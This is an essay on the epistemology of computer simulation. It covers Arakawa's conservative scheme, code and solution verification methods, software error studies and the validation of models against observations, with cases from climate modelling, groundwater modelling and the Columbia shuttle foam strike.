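Frigg and Reiss then concede that simulation brings an old problem into modelling in a new way. The problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that a failed test does not show which of several assumptions is to blame. If a model solved on paper does not fit the data, and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be wrong. If a simulation does not fit, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm or both. Frigg and Reiss agree that the problem has no general solution.

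### Phillips's atmosphere and Arakawa's scheme

In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips ran the first successful computer model of the atmosphere's general circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds around the globe. Stone explains in *Numerical Models* that Phillips had simplified the equations to suit the computers of the time. For example, the model ignored the Earth's curvature, except that the effect of the planet's rotation changed steadily with latitude.

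At first the output looked much like real weather maps. The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* reports that the flow began to look strange after about twenty simulated days, and that by thirty days the simulation had reached conditions never seen on Earth.

The instability could have come from the physics, the code, the rounding or the discretisation. Phillips and his colleagues first suspected rounding, but the usual remedies did not help. In 1959 Phillips traced the problem to the grid. Lilly (2007), in *Non-linear Computational Instability*, recalls that unexplained instabilities had affected many early calculations of this kind.

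A grid cannot represent a wave shorter than two grid intervals, so such a wave shows up as a longer one. This error is called aliasing. Short waves keep arising because the equations multiply one pattern by another. For example, multiplying two waves that are each three intervals long produces a wave 1.5 intervals long. At successive grid points, the short wave and a wave three intervals long both have the values 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The program therefore treats the short wave as part of the long one, which can then grow falsely at every step.

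Akio Arakawa, a meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a remedy. Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, started from a simplified case, a flow in two dimensions without friction:

∂ζ/∂t = (∂ζ/∂x)(∂ψ/∂y) − (∂ζ/∂y)(∂ψ/∂x)

Here ζ is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point, and ψ is the stream function, whose contour lines the flow follows. The right-hand side describes how the flow carries vorticity from place to place. In a closed region, this equation conserves the total kinetic energy and the total squared vorticity, a quantity closely related to enstrophy.

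The usual discretisation conserves neither. After tens of time steps, the simulated eddies stretch into thin filaments, which meteorologists called "noodling". The filaments then intensify and the energy explodes.

Calculus offers three equivalent ways to write the right-hand side. On a grid they are equally accurate, in the sense that the error of each shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, but they do not conserve the same things:

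| Form put on the grid | Conserves energy | Conserves squared vorticity |
|---|---|---|
| (∂ζ/∂x)(∂ψ/∂y) − (∂ζ/∂y)(∂ψ/∂x) | no | no |
| ∂/∂x(ζ ∂ψ/∂y) − ∂/∂y(ζ ∂ψ/∂x) | yes | no |
| ∂/∂y(ψ ∂ζ/∂x) − ∂/∂x(ψ ∂ζ/∂y) | no | yes |
| Average of all three | yes | yes |

Arakawa used the average of the three forms. Any false energy from the first form cancels against the third, and any false squared vorticity cancels against the second. This keeps the values from exploding, because if the squares of all the vorticities always add up to 100, no single value can exceed 10. Arakawa's proof covers the grid in space, and he left errors from the time steps to a second paper. The scheme became a basic part of the Los Angeles climate model, and many other groups adopted it.

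### Solved or replaced

Did Arakawa find a better way to solve the original equations, or did he replace them? Some colleagues objected at the time that nature does not conserve enstrophy. According to the American Institute of Physics, Arakawa replied that holding it constant was only a way to make the calculation behave more realistically.

The philosopher Johannes Lenhard uses climate models to argue that modellers do more than solve equations they already have. *Computer Simulation* (Lenhard 2007) describes building a simulation as a cooperation between modelling and experimenting, through which the phenomena influence the model directly. *Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard 2005) likewise argues that validating a simulation takes more than judging its computational methods. On this view, Phillips's failed run was an experiment, and Arakawa's response was partly a new model.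 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Arakawa's scheme as a case in which modellers chose equations to cancel discretisation errors, and concludes that Frigg and Reiss's argument fails.

This goes too far for the equation that Arakawa analysed in 1966. That equation conserves squared vorticity, though nature may not, so a scheme that also conserves it is more faithful to the equation in that respect. But when a wave travels diagonally across the grid, Arakawa's scheme has twice the usual scheme's error in the wave's speed. Arakawa accepted such errors to get the right long-run behaviour. He was still solving the equation, and he worked out the scheme without comparing any output with the weather.

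Arakawa even made it a principle to keep the two questions apart. Modellers have to add terms for motions too small for the grid to represent, and he wrote that they should choose these terms "by physical considerations only", rather than to absorb false energy created by the arithmetic.

The full atmosphere is a harder case for Frigg and Reiss. Air moves in three dimensions, and a spinning column of air spins faster when it stretches, so the exact equations no longer conserve squared vorticity, and conserving it in a model really is a numerical device. Other modellers damped the false growth instead. A damping term can both represent real friction and suppress numerical errors, and then it may be impossible to say how much of it is physics.

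In the 1970s James Hansen's group at NASA began using Arakawa's scheme with grid cells up to a thousand kilometres wide, so barely a dozen covered the contiguous United States. The model still produced a jet stream, although the real one is often narrower than one of those cells. The output can hardly have been close to the true solution in detail. People took it seriously largely because it resembled the atmosphere, which supports Winsberg's point about testing packages.

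The case therefore weakens the second step of Frigg and Reiss's argument most. The two questions are distinct, and Arakawa could treat one of them on its own for a simple equation, but scientists often cannot do so for a full climate model, and what they are justified in believing depends on what they can find out. The case is less of a problem for the claim that the question about the solution is mathematical. Proving that a scheme conserves energy is mathematics, but deciding that energy matters more than the exact speed of a wave requires knowledge of the atmosphere. Frigg and Reiss allow for this by letting the context determine how accurate the solution must be.

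### What "new" should mean

The two sides agree on a good deal, and part of their dispute is about the word "new". Frigg and Reiss call it an important and novel question how theory can still support a model after programmers have transformed its equations for a computer, but they don't think it amounts to a revolution.

In *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, Imbert (2019) argues that novelty should depend on whether simulations need a different analysis from other ways of forming beliefs, not on which topics philosophers have discussed before. An old question can need a new answer, just as solving a new type of equation is an achievement even though people have long solved equations.

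To find out whether simulations need a different analysis, Imbert borrows a method from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who judges practices by whether they lead people to true beliefs or to errors. Imbert argues that philosophers should look for the points at which a simulation study can go wrong, and ask which of scientists' habits and rules make errors there more or less likely. Simulations raise a new problem if some of those points exist only in computing.

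Random numbers are Imbert's main example. Many simulations need huge quantities of them, and the programs that generate them are often flawed. In 2007 researchers found defects in 40 of the 58 generators in a widely available scientific library. Even a good generator can fail if a scientist starts it from the computer's clock, because jobs launched at the same moment then repeat the same calculation. Thousands of seemingly independent results may be copies of far fewer. The conclusion can therefore be wrong even when the model is perfect, and the output will look plausible either way.

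Frigg and Reiss might call this a problem for mathematicians. Imbert answers that a problem can belong to two disciplines. Mathematicians can test a generator, but the reliability of published results also depends on whether scientists know about the tests, use them and report which generator they chose.

Imbert also criticises Winsberg. Simulations are general-purpose tools, so it is easy to find some that are not downward, motley or autonomous. But the three features may be more common in simulations than in other models, because computers let scientists take on complicated and uncertain cases that they would otherwise have left alone. This seems the best way to understand Winsberg's claim. It also means that philosophers cannot settle how much is new by analysing a single model, and would have to compare how scientists in different fields work.

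## Verification: whether the computer solved the equations

Verification checks how well the computer solved a model's equations, not the model itself. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) divides it into two tasks. In code verification, testers look for mistakes in the program or its algorithm, usually once for each set of options. In solution verification, they estimate how far a particular output is from the true solution. Even a program without bugs has numerical errors, so they have to repeat this estimate for every substantially new simulation.

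For the aluminium bar, finding the overwriting bug is code verification, and estimating the gap between 37.5 and 31.7 °C is solution verification. Code verification has to come first, because an error estimate from a faulty program may be worthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers long neglected code verification, probably because they saw it as a problem for computer science.

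### Testing the code against a known answer

The weakest test Roy lists is to ask an expert whether the output looks right. The strictest is to check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. For a grid spacing h, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where p is called the order of accuracy. Mathematicians can work out p from the discretisation before anyone runs the program. Testers then compare it with the order they observe on two grids:

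p = ln(E₂ / E₁) / ln r

Here E₂ is the error on the coarser grid, E₁ the error on the finer one, and r the ratio of the two spacings. In the rule for the bar, the error is proportional to the time step and to the square of the spacing. If a tester halves the spacing and quarters the time step, the error should therefore fall to about a quarter, which means that p is 2. The exact temperature 2 centimetres from the heater after two seconds is 31.7 °C, so the test is easy to carry out:

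| Spacing and time step | Correct program (°C) | Error | Program with overwriting bug (°C) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm, 1 s | 37.5 | 5.8 | 39.1 | 7.3 |
| 1 cm, 0.25 s | 33.2 | 1.5 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

On the coarse grid, the two programs are about equally inaccurate. When the grid is refined, the correct program's error falls almost exactly as it should, while the faulty program's error grows. Further refinement in the same way would not correct the faulty program, whose answer settles at about 38.6 °C. That is the right answer for a metal whose α is a third larger, so a program can converge on the solution of the wrong equation.

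Few equations of practical interest have exact solutions, and the ones that do are often too simple to test the whole program. Roy's example is the flow between two plates when one slides past the other. The fluid's speed changes at a constant rate across the gap. The term for friction within the fluid depends on how that rate varies, so it is zero everywhere, and a bug in it could go unnoticed.

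Testers can avoid this problem with a manufactured solution, which means choosing an answer first and then changing the equation to fit it. For the bar, leaving out units, a tester might choose the temperature T = eᵗ sin x. This function does not satisfy the heat equation, but substituting it shows what is missing, and the tester adds the missing part as a source term:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x² + (1 + α) eᵗ sin x

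The chosen function solves this new equation exactly. The tester adds the source term to the code, takes the starting temperatures and the temperatures at both ends from the chosen function, and runs the program on several grids. If the error doesn't shrink at the expected rate, something is wrong with the code or the algorithm. No real bar heats up like this, but the engineer Patrick Roache points out in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that the solution need not be physically realistic, because verification is purely mathematical.

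The method also works for much harder equations. Roy describes testing two programs for gas flow without friction on five grids, ranging from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both programs should have been second-order. One approached an order of 2, and the other came out slightly higher. Roy thought a still finer grid would probably clarify the second result. To use the method, testers must be able to alter the code, and they need a new source term for each option that changes the equations. The method also doesn't detect mistakes that only make a program slow or likely to crash.

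Roache argues that people can read source code endlessly without verifying it, but that once a program passes a grid convergence test, "it would take some strange coding to nullify this test". One possible exception is code that limits the range of some parameter, if the test runs never reached that limit.

### Estimating the error when no one knows the answer

In solution verification there is usually no exact answer to compare with, or scientists would not need the simulation. They can still learn something from how the output changes between grids. Suppose a program gives 0.9600 on a coarse grid, 0.9900 on a grid twice as fine, and 0.9975 on one twice as fine again. Calling these f₃, f₂ and f₁, with r = 2, the observed order is:

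p = ln[(f₂ − f₃) / (f₁ − f₂)] / ln r = ln(0.0300 / 0.0075) / ln 2 = 2

Each change is a quarter of the previous one. If that pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to a third of the last one, so the value on an infinitely fine grid would be:

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1) = 0.9975 + 0.0075 / 3 = 1.0000

This is called Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it to compute the stresses in a masonry dam by hand. The true solution is about as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated value as short of it, so in 1994 Roache proposed reporting a wider error band, the grid convergence index (GCI):

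GCI = Fₛ × |f₁ − f₂| / [f₁ × (rᵖ − 1)] = 1.25 × 0.0075 / (0.9975 × 3) ≈ 0.0031

The index is about 0.3%. The safety factor Fₛ is 1.25 when three grids confirm the expected order and 3 when there are only two, because the order must then be assumed. Roy cites two studies of fluid-flow problems in which a factor of 1.25 worked well, but says experts still disagreed over what factor would give 95% confidence.

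Some researchers report the percentage difference between two grids as the error, which can be very misleading. By Roy's calculation, a 5% difference means an error of about 0.7% if the method is third-order and the grid spacing is halved, but about 9% if the method is first-order and the spacing differs by a factor of 1.5.

Real results are rarely as tidy as the example. In *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NPARC Alliance, a US partnership that develops airflow simulation software, the pressure recovered by a supersonic engine inlet is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, probably because of factors such as stretched grid cells, shock waves and the turbulence model. The extrapolated value is 0.9713, and the grid convergence index is about 0.1%.

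### When refinement fails

These formulas assume that the solution is smooth and that the grids are fine enough for the error to follow the simple power law. Roy warns that on coarser grids the extrapolation may be no better than random, and that no safety factor is sure to be large enough. The NASA researcher David Lockard cites an observation that for steady flows the expected order often appears only once the error has fallen to about 0.1%. Engineers may therefore not be able to confirm the error estimate until the error is too small to worry them.

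Extrapolation assumes that the flow is smooth, but across a shock wave the pressure jumps over a distance much smaller than a grid cell. The NPARC Alliance says extrapolation is invalid near a shock but can be used for quantities computed from the whole flow, such as pressure recovery.

Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, also makes weather and climate models harder to verify. The simulated temperature in Paris on the sixtieth day, for example, does not converge on one value as the grid gets finer. Modellers can compare long-term averages instead, but these also vary by chance from run to run, and that variation may hide the effect of the grid.

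Parameterisations are an even more basic obstacle. Refinement is supposed to bring the output closer to the solution of one fixed set of equations, but parameterisations can change with the grid. When E3SM's developers moved to a 3.25-kilometre grid, they dropped the formula for deep convection, which changed the equations as well as the grid. Modellers who keep a cloud formula may still have to adjust its humidity threshold, because average humidity varies more among small cells than among large ones. Extrapolating from such runs has no clear meaning. Modellers can still study the dynamics separately, by testing it on simplified flows or, as Arakawa did, by proving what a scheme conserves. But they cannot calculate a meaningful grid convergence index for climate sensitivity, because it depends on the formulas as much as on the dynamics.

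### Moving a climate model to a new machine

Climate centres regularly replace their supercomputers and compilers. If a program gives exactly the same digits as before, the change has done no harm. But a new machine or compiler usually rounds differently, which is enough to change the simulated weather. The programmers then need to know whether the difference comes from harmless rounding or from a mistake that has changed the simulated climate.

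The US National Center for Atmospheric Research uses a statistical test, published by Allison Baker and colleagues in 2015, to check whether its climate model still gives consistent results on a new machine. The centre first runs the model 151 times on a trusted machine, for one simulated year each. The runs differ only by changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperatures, so their spread shows how much the results vary when nothing of substance has changed. For each run, the program averages well over a hundred variables over the globe and the year. Many of these averages rise and fall together, so the test combines them into a smaller set of uncorrelated scores. The centre then makes three runs on the new machine. If at least three scores fall outside the normal range in at least two of these runs, the new set-up fails and the programmers look for the cause.

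The test can only show that the new machine produces the same climate as the old one. It can miss a bug that was already in the code, because both machines run that code, and a change confined to one region may not show up in the global averages.

### Evidence of errors

One way to find out how much coding mistakes matter is to have several teams write programs from the same mathematics and compare them. Scientists seldom do this because they tend to share code, but competing oil-exploration companies had written their own programs in secret. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine of these commercial packages for processing seismic data, the echoes geologists use to infer the structure of underground rock.

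All nine packages processed the same data with the same settings, which a 46-page document specified. Hatton compared their results after each of the 14 published algorithms in the main sequence. After reading the data, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, about the limit of the arithmetic's precision. By the time the data were ready for a geologist to interpret, the packages differed by around 100% on Hatton's measure of average disagreement. Agreement had dropped from six significant figures to one, but some interpretations required two or three. Hatton warned that such differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

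Differences between computers could not explain most of the disagreement between packages. In an earlier study, a single package's results still agreed to four figures on different machines. The disagreements also followed patterns in the data instead of being random, and different packages were the outlier at different stages. Hatton's team reported several discrepancies to the developers, and each one disappeared when the developers found and corrected a fault. It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) quotes a fuller account of the experiment, in which disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

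Hatton blamed software faults for the disagreement. His explanation is convincing for the discrepancies that developers traced, but they did not trace all of them. Two teams can also turn the same formula into different arithmetic without either making a mistake. Raw seismic data contain at least as much noise as signal, which may make the results unusually sensitive. Still, the programs were mature products from companies with formal quality checks.

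Hatton also used software to search the code of 55 Fortran packages from many fields for faults, without running it. The software found about 12 serious faults per thousand executable lines. Many such faults never cause a failure, and Hatton notes in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers have put much more effort into counting defects than into measuring their effect on output.

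In 2012 Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook collected reports and corrections of defects in several leading climate models and found far fewer per line of code than in well-known open-source programs of similar size. This could mean that climate modellers are careful, since they run their models constantly and examine the output closely. It could also mean that they overlook or don't record many bugs, particularly ones that leave the simulated climate looking plausible. Established models do contain errors, as modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found in theirs.

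### Too many paths to test

The philosopher John Symons and the computer scientist Jack Horner think such counts cannot remove a deeper uncertainty. In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), they start from the "if" statements in programs, such as an instruction to form cloud only if the air is humid enough. Each one gives the computer two possible routes, so each can double the number of paths through the program. With one such branch every ten lines, a program of 1,000 lines has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing every path at one per second would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe. Even 300 lines give about a billion paths, which would take 34 years to test, and climate models have hundreds of thousands of lines.

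Scientists can test a thermometer at a sample of temperatures and use statistics to estimate its errors at the rest, but Symons and Horner argue that this approach does not generally work for software. Familiar statistical methods require errors that behave like random variables, and nothing guarantees that a program's errors do. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 °C is unlikely to be wildly wrong at 21 °C, but a program that works when the input is 20 °C may take a different branch at 21 °C and fail completely. Symons and Horner conclude that no general method can determine how errors are distributed in a program of realistic size.

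They also reject several proposed solutions. A second program could run the tests automatically, but someone would have to test that program too. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, add that years of trouble-free use test only a tiny fraction of the possible paths through a program. In an earlier exchange, the philosopher Nicola Angius argued that effective methods do exist, including programs like Hatton's that search code for faults. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agree that scientists should use these tools more, but object that tools that never run the code cannot detect errors that depend on values computed during a run.

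The count of paths is correct, but it exaggerates the difficulty of testing. If a hundred branches don't affect one another, a tester can check both sides of each with a few hundred tests at most. Julian Newman similarly argues that well-built software consists of modules that people can understand and correct separately. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for Trust* that good design also hides a module's details from the people who use it. The older parts of E3SM, which nobody fully understands, don't fit Newman's description of well-built software.

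The statistical part of the argument is weaker. A tester can estimate how often a program fails by drawing test cases at random from the cases in which people will use it, without knowing how errors are spread over its paths. If 3,000 such cases produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses. Horner and Symons themselves later reported that four decades of studies agree well on average error rates in software.

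This answer depends on two conditions that climate models do not meet. The tester must be able to recognise a wrong output, which is hard when nobody knows the right one. The test cases must also resemble later use, and a simulation of a much warmer century may run branches of the code that no simulation of the present climate has reached.

Symons and Horner's argument therefore applies more to some parts of a model than to others. The code that solves the equations of motion repeats much the same arithmetic in every cell at every step, so a mistake there is likely to degrade the order of accuracy. Cloud and rain formulas are full of thresholds and special cases, and they often have neither an exact solution nor a fixed equation to converge on.

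## Validation: what a match with observations supports

A program can solve its equations accurately and still be wrong about the world if the equations or their inputs are wrong. Validation checks whether a model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose, usually by comparing its output with observations. A match is weaker evidence for the model when it has other plausible explanations.

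Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that it is true. They worried about this because US government scientists were using models to judge whether a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could safely hold nuclear waste, and the Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

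### Why a match is not a proof

A correct model would match the observations, but a match does not show that the model is correct. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds this person at home can't conclude that it is raining, because the person may have stayed in for another reason.

Groundwater modellers divide the rock into blocks that may be kilometres across and assign each one a number for how easily water passes through it. Their measurements come from much smaller volumes of rock, and they generally don't know how these relate to the value for a whole block. They would have to dig up the whole site to know every value exactly, and even drilling many more holes could change how the water flows.

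With inputs this uncertain, different models can produce the same output, which scientists call non-uniqueness. Suppose a modeller overestimates by a factor of two both how fast rain soaks into the ground and how easily water passes through the rock. In a simple aquifer, the two errors cancel in the simulated water levels, so comparing those levels with measurements from real wells won't reveal the mistake. But the simulated water, along with any contamination it carries, moves twice as fast as the real water.

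Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model, though a larger and more varied set of matches makes it more probable that the model is sound. As they acknowledge, this limit applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it is no reason to trust models less than well-tested theories. They give stronger evidence from practice, citing a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models often match past data well and then fail, either because the modellers misunderstood the system or because conditions changed in ways they had not foreseen.

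### Adequacy for purpose

Rykiel (1996) noted that some writers on ecological models called validation essential while others called it impossible. Engineers avoid this contradiction by calling a model valid only for a given use and within a given tolerance. The faulty groundwater model is good enough to predict water levels in the same wells under similar conditions, but not how long nuclear waste will stay in place.

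Oreskes and colleagues had already answered versions of this reply. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had proposed validating a model for a specific process, site or range of conditions, and relaxing the required accuracy to something "still acceptable" if the data could never support the original target. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. Other researchers asked only that models be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues replied that the regulations might themselves be inadequate. Both answers are fair warnings about the choice of purpose, but they do not show that a model can't meet a purpose once someone has stated it. Modellers can also reduce the temptation to relax the required accuracy by fixing it before they see how the model compares with observations.

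Wendy Parker generalised the engineers' practice in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009). She argued that a match with observations may confirm that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself. Scientists usually know already that a model is false as a whole, because it contains idealisations such as a cloud formula with a fixed humidity threshold. If they let each success raise their confidence in the whole model, they may trust it for questions that its idealisations make it unfit to answer.

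Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, distinguishes two senses in which a model can be adequate for a purpose. It is adequate in a single instance if using it there achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. In Parker's example, a model of storm surge (the rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast) is adequate in the second sense if US hurricane forecasters, using it in their usual way, would nearly always be right about whether the water will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

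A type of use thus includes the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the model. The same surge model might fail if forecasters changed how they estimated the starting conditions, because the model might amplify the errors of the new method. Climate scientists have also made judgements that fit Parker's account. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference paper, describes how they excluded or gave less weight to some models in the sixth phase of CMIP when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

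The main objection is that adequacy may be as hard to establish as truth. Forecasters can test a surge model directly, since every hurricane provides another case. But scientists cannot directly test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear accident until one happens, or a climate projection for 2100 until that year. In such cases they have to rely on indirect tests, such as checking whether the model correctly simulates how other materials spread elsewhere. Success over flat ground may be weak evidence that the model will work for a reactor surrounded by hills.

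For this reason the philosopher Joel Katzav thinks that adequacy for predicting long-term climate change within a given margin is the wrong standard. He thinks scientists should instead assess whether the models' results are "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes that scientists have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. This reply preserves the definition but does not supply the missing evidence. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall would still want to know how probable each possibility is.

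Even when there is evidence, combining it takes judgement. In one of Parker's examples, researchers wanted to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands over the rest of the century. They checked whether one component of their model correctly placed past lake levels above or below the thresholds at which damage begins. They also asked experts and local stakeholders whether changes to the simulated dikes reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. After answering yes to a series of such questions, they judged the model adequate, but they did not explain why those answers were enough.

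More recently, Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, used a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for data when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use them. The same difficulty could arise with CMIP's shared archive, since a modelling centre can't foresee every question that people will use its output to answer.

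### From single processes to the whole system

Testing a model at several levels is one way to guard against errors that cancel. The US National Academies note that validation data sometimes come from a carefully planned hierarchy of controlled experiments. To validate a model of a jet engine, engineers might start with precise measurements of a single fuel droplet evaporating in hot air. They would then test a burning spray, a complete combustion chamber and finally the whole engine, where many processes act at once and there is less room for instruments.

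If the droplets evaporate too fast in the model and the flame burns too slowly, the two errors could cancel and the engine's simulated power could still be right. The droplet experiment would expose the first error because there is no flame to offset it. But good results at the lower levels don't guarantee a good result for the engine, because some interactions appear only when the parts work together. And a model with a poor result for one part may still be adequate, as Parker points out, if another part reliably compensates for the error.

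Modellers have no such convenient experiments for a glacier. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) adapt the engineers' standards to learned models, using the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as an example. Modellers first check their code on simple problems. They then adjust uncertain inputs, such as friction under the ice, to match the glacier's measured surface speed. For validation, they simulate how the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, moved over the past decade. Their goal is to predict how much ice the glacier will have gained or lost by 2100. At each step, the processes become more complex and the supporting data scarcer.

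### Comparing the difference with the uncertainties

At any of these levels, someone has to decide whether the simulation and the measurement agree. Suppose a simulation gives 102 and an experiment gives 100. The numerical solution has an uncertainty of 1, the inputs contribute an uncertainty of 2, and the measurement has an uncertainty of 2. If these errors are independent, they will often partly offset one another, so engineers add their squares and take the square root:

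√(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3

Even a perfect model would typically differ from the experiment by about 3, so the difference of 2 does not show that the model is wrong. The model could still be wrong, because one that is really 2 too high would produce this result just as easily. If the uncertainties are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the model's error is about −4 to 8.

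That range may be narrow enough for a user who can tolerate an error of 10, but it is too wide for one who needs to be within 1. Reporting only that the results "agree within the uncertainties" doesn't tell either user whether the model is accurate enough. It can also make a model look better when less is known. If all three uncertainties were ten times larger, a difference of 20 would count as agreement, while if they were ten times smaller, the original difference of 2 would clearly show that something was wrong with the model.

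### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a match is good evidence for a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well if it were false. For a simulation, this means asking whether the match would have been unlikely if the hypothesis about the model were false. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, argued that Mayo's approach could significantly improve how scientists evaluate simulation models.

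The same match can be a severe test of one hypothesis but not of another. The claim that the model in the example is off by less than 10 has passed a severe test, because if it were off by 10 or more, a difference of 2 or less would turn up less than 1% of the time. The match gives little support to the claim that the model is off by less than 1. A model that was off by 2 would still produce a difference of 2 or less about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect model, so the match hardly distinguishes between them.

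Matching observations is also a less severe test if scientists tuned the model until it fitted them, because the fit may then have been likely whether or not the model was sound. New data make a better test, but Oreskes and colleagues report that groundwater modellers who set aside part of their data for checking almost always had to adjust the model again afterwards, so they ended up using those data for tuning too.

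The criterion is hard to apply to a large simulation. To calculate how often a bad model would match the data, scientists need to know how it might be bad. The numerical example had only one possible fault, a fixed offset. A climate model may contain faults nobody has thought of, so scientists usually have to judge the severity of a test informally.

### The foam that struck Columbia

A model may pass severe tests within one range of conditions and then fail outside it. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which calculates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

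p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical. Engineers had checked the formula against impact tests with pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches, or about 0.05 litres.

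Investigators later estimated that the foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece. One of the engineers' own estimates during the flight was 640 times. The foam's diameter was three times the formula's stated maximum, but its speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within the limits, so an engineer who checked only those three inputs would have seen nothing wrong.

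Crater predicted that the debris would have gone deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and partly because it did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. In giving the first reason, they assumed that the program's bias would stay the same for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger, which nobody had tested.

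The fatal damage was elsewhere, on the hard carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. For these the engineers used a similar formula, which others had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It implied that ice would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam, fired at 237 metres per second in a test that July, punched a hole about 40 centimetres across in one of the panels.

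In Parker's terms, the engineers had moved to a different type of use. They normally used Crater to assess small debris, usually ice, and had never used it during a flight. The engineer who ran it had formal training but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. The team never fully explained the assumptions and uncertainties to the managers who had to decide what to do.

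### What past climate projections support

Climate scientists also use models beyond the conditions in which they can test them, but they can now check some old projections against what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with later global temperatures, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

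A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, which looks at warming relative to forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

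ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, in the same units. This is the response while the climate is still adjusting, so it is smaller than climate sensitivity.

| Comparison | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming relative to forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

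The most famous projection in the set came from James Hansen's group in 1988. The scenario the group considered most plausible had about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Its warming for a given forcing was therefore about a fifth too high, which is within the uncertainties.

This is a fairly severe test of the claim that rising greenhouse gases would warm the planet at about the projected rate. In the early 1970s scientists had little evidence of warming, and many thought the world had been cooling for decades. Modellers could not have tuned their projections to temperatures not yet measured. The 17 projections had an average skill score of 0.69 on both comparisons. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than assuming that temperatures would not change.

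However, the counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because the 17 projections include three scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model. "Consistent" is also an easy standard to meet when the uncertainties are large. For the projection from 2001, the skill score relative to forcing could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

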